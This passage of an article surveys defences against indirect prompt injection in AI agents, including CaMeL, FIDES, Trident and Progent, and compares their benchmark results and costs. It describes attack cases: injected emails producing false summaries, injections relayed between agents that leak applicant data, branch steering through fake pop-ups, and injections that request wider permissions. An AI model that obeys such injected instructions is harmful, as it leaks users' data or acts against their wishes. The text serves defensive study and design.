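4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before it sends anything, it can check a policy, such as whether Tom may see information from these emails.
5. The software sends the summary to Tom.

The contact list isn't leaked, because the program has no step that looks it up or sends anything to an outside address, and the reading model can't add one even if it follows the hidden instruction completely. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the attack doesn't weaken it.

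CaMeL controls which actions the agent takes, but it can't ensure that the content of those actions is true or relevant. The same email could still make the reading model write that the school has cancelled. The software would send this false summary to Tom, and every check would pass, because the steps and the recipient are what the employee asked for. Tom might then send the guides home. The reading model could also solve a puzzle in one of the emails and return the answer instead of a summary, and the program would still send this useless message to Tom.

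Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, also point out that a summary can repeat a hidden instruction, and a reader may then follow it. They recommend checking the output as well as the tool calls.

CaMeL also makes agents much less useful. *Trident* (2026) compares several such designs on AgentDojo. Without attacks, an ordinary GPT-4.1 agent completed 82.5% of the tasks, and one with CaMeL completed 42.3% at nearly three times the price. The planner has to write a program without seeing the data it will process, so unexpected data can make the plan fail. The loss seems to be smaller for stronger models. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

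### Where the separation leaks

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of them. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained an injection, which the first two agents kept away from their planners. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well as the colleague.

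One defence gives agents two channels for talking to each other, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't see. In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the two channels.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation it could foresee. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each plan went unused. The design kept up to 57% of leading models' performance on OSWorld.

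An attacker can't add a new action to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice, the agent may click an advert that looks like one. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It is the on-screen equivalent of the false summary, and methods such as LaSM, which make a model better at closing pop-ups, don't rule it out.

### When the email has to decide the next step

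Many useful tasks can't be planned in advance. In *Trident*'s main example, a manager forwards a caterer's email with an invoice and several requests, and the user tells the agent to handle them and pay from the team account. CaMeL's planner can't plan for the caterer's requests before anyone reads the email.

In Trident's design, the planner does not read the email, but it can ask the reading model questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice. A third model writes the agent's permissions from the user's request before any model reads the email. In the example, the agent may make one payment of up to $5,000, and only to a supplier in the company's records. The account number also comes from those records, so a line in the email announcing new bank details has no effect. But the amount comes from the email, so an inflated invoice within the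 limit could still get through.

Trident also measures how much the email can influence the plan. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so it can lead the agent to one of two courses of action. With *b* bits in total, counting signals such as a failed request, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action. Trident includes a computer-checked proof of this limit. In practice the limit is loose, because answers in a typical run on the hardest tasks carried 19 to 26 bits, and even 19 bits allow about 524,000 courses of action. The tests did not enforce a tight limit, so the good results came from hiding the text, restricting permissions and asking the user.

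The comparison used AgentDojo and ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks in which the agent nearly always has to read something before deciding what to do. The results are for GPT-4.1. The FIDES design labels data by its source and hides untrusted values from the planner.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed, under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded | Cost per AgentDojo run |
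|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 20.2% | 68.1% | 1.2 cents |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 9.8% | 0% | 3.4 cents |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% | 2.5 cents |
| FIDES, can ask the user | 50.5% | 36.6% | 6.5% | 2.6 cents |
| Trident | 68.0% | 54.2% | 4.1% | 11.9 cents |

The attack rates in the last two rows are for a user who approves everything. CaMeL and the basic version of FIDES stop the attacks but complete almost none of the work. With this model, Trident completes the most work under attack, but it costs about ten times as much as an unprotected agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES did better than Trident (75.2% versus 64.4%) when it could ask the user.

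Permissions have to come from a source the attacker can't influence. Progent, another system in the comparison, has a model write narrow permissions and then update them as tool results arrive. An attacker can therefore use an injection in those results to request wider permissions. When the testers approved every update, 7.0% to 41.8% of ReplanInject attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

### Asking the user

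No ReplanInject attack succeeded against Trident or FIDES when the user rejected every approval request that showed the attacker's action. Real users will be less careful. Trident required approval about once per task, and with GPT-4.1 only 8.8% of the requests showed the attacker's action. A user would see about ten legitimate requests for each malicious one, even though every run in that test contained an attack. In ordinary use, the malicious request might come after months of legitimate ones, when the user has stopped reading them.

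The number of requests therefore matters as much as their wording. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that agents tracking where their data came from needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human interventions than a basic agent while completing the same share of tasks. Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. An agent could read a calendar without asking, ask for quick confirmation before moving a file, and get strong approval before sending money or emailing outsiders.

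A confirmation request also has to give the user enough information to judge it. If an agent asks whether to pay a supplier at a new account, the user can't tell from the account number alone whether the supplier changed banks. The user may have to phone the supplier to check, which makes the agent less convenient.

### Can the problem be solved?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to resist injections, and recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic generally report progress. Independent results also suggest progress. Peters-Gill and colleagues used 949 attacks, which succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 without CaMeL and never on GPT-5.5.

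None of the three companies presents training as a complete solution. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports good results but warns that the model can still follow malicious instructions. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. But they call the vulnerability "not fully solvable" through training alone, and call for defences at every layer of the system. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

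David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is more pessimistic, and advises developers to plan for attacks that succeed. A developer who expects training to keep improving might let an agent send email and make payments freely if its model does well in tests, while one who shares David C's view would restrict those actions however good the results were.

The adaptive tests support David C's view, and several of the researchers who ran the largest set work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those tests mostly involved add-on defences and models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show that the newest models would fail as often. GPT-5.5's perfect score came from a test with fixed attacks, so it doesn't show that the newest models would resist adaptive ones, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading it as immunity.

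Limiting the damage makes sense whichever side is right about training. Suppose attackers send 10,000 malicious emails to payment agents and each has a 0.1% chance of working, so about ten succeed. If each successful email can move $50,000, the expected loss is $500,000, and a $500 limit on payments cuts it to $5,000. Training that halved the success rate would halve either figure.

Whether the problem can be solved also depends on what the user asks for. When the steps are clear from the request, a design like CaMeL can rule out unauthorised actions, but not false summaries. When a user tells the agent to do whatever an email says, the email is the only guide to what the user wants, and an attacker may have written part of it. Trident's designers conclude that no policy can always tell the attacker's instructions from the ones the user wants followed in that case, so the user has to make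 the request more specific or check the actions before the agent takes them.
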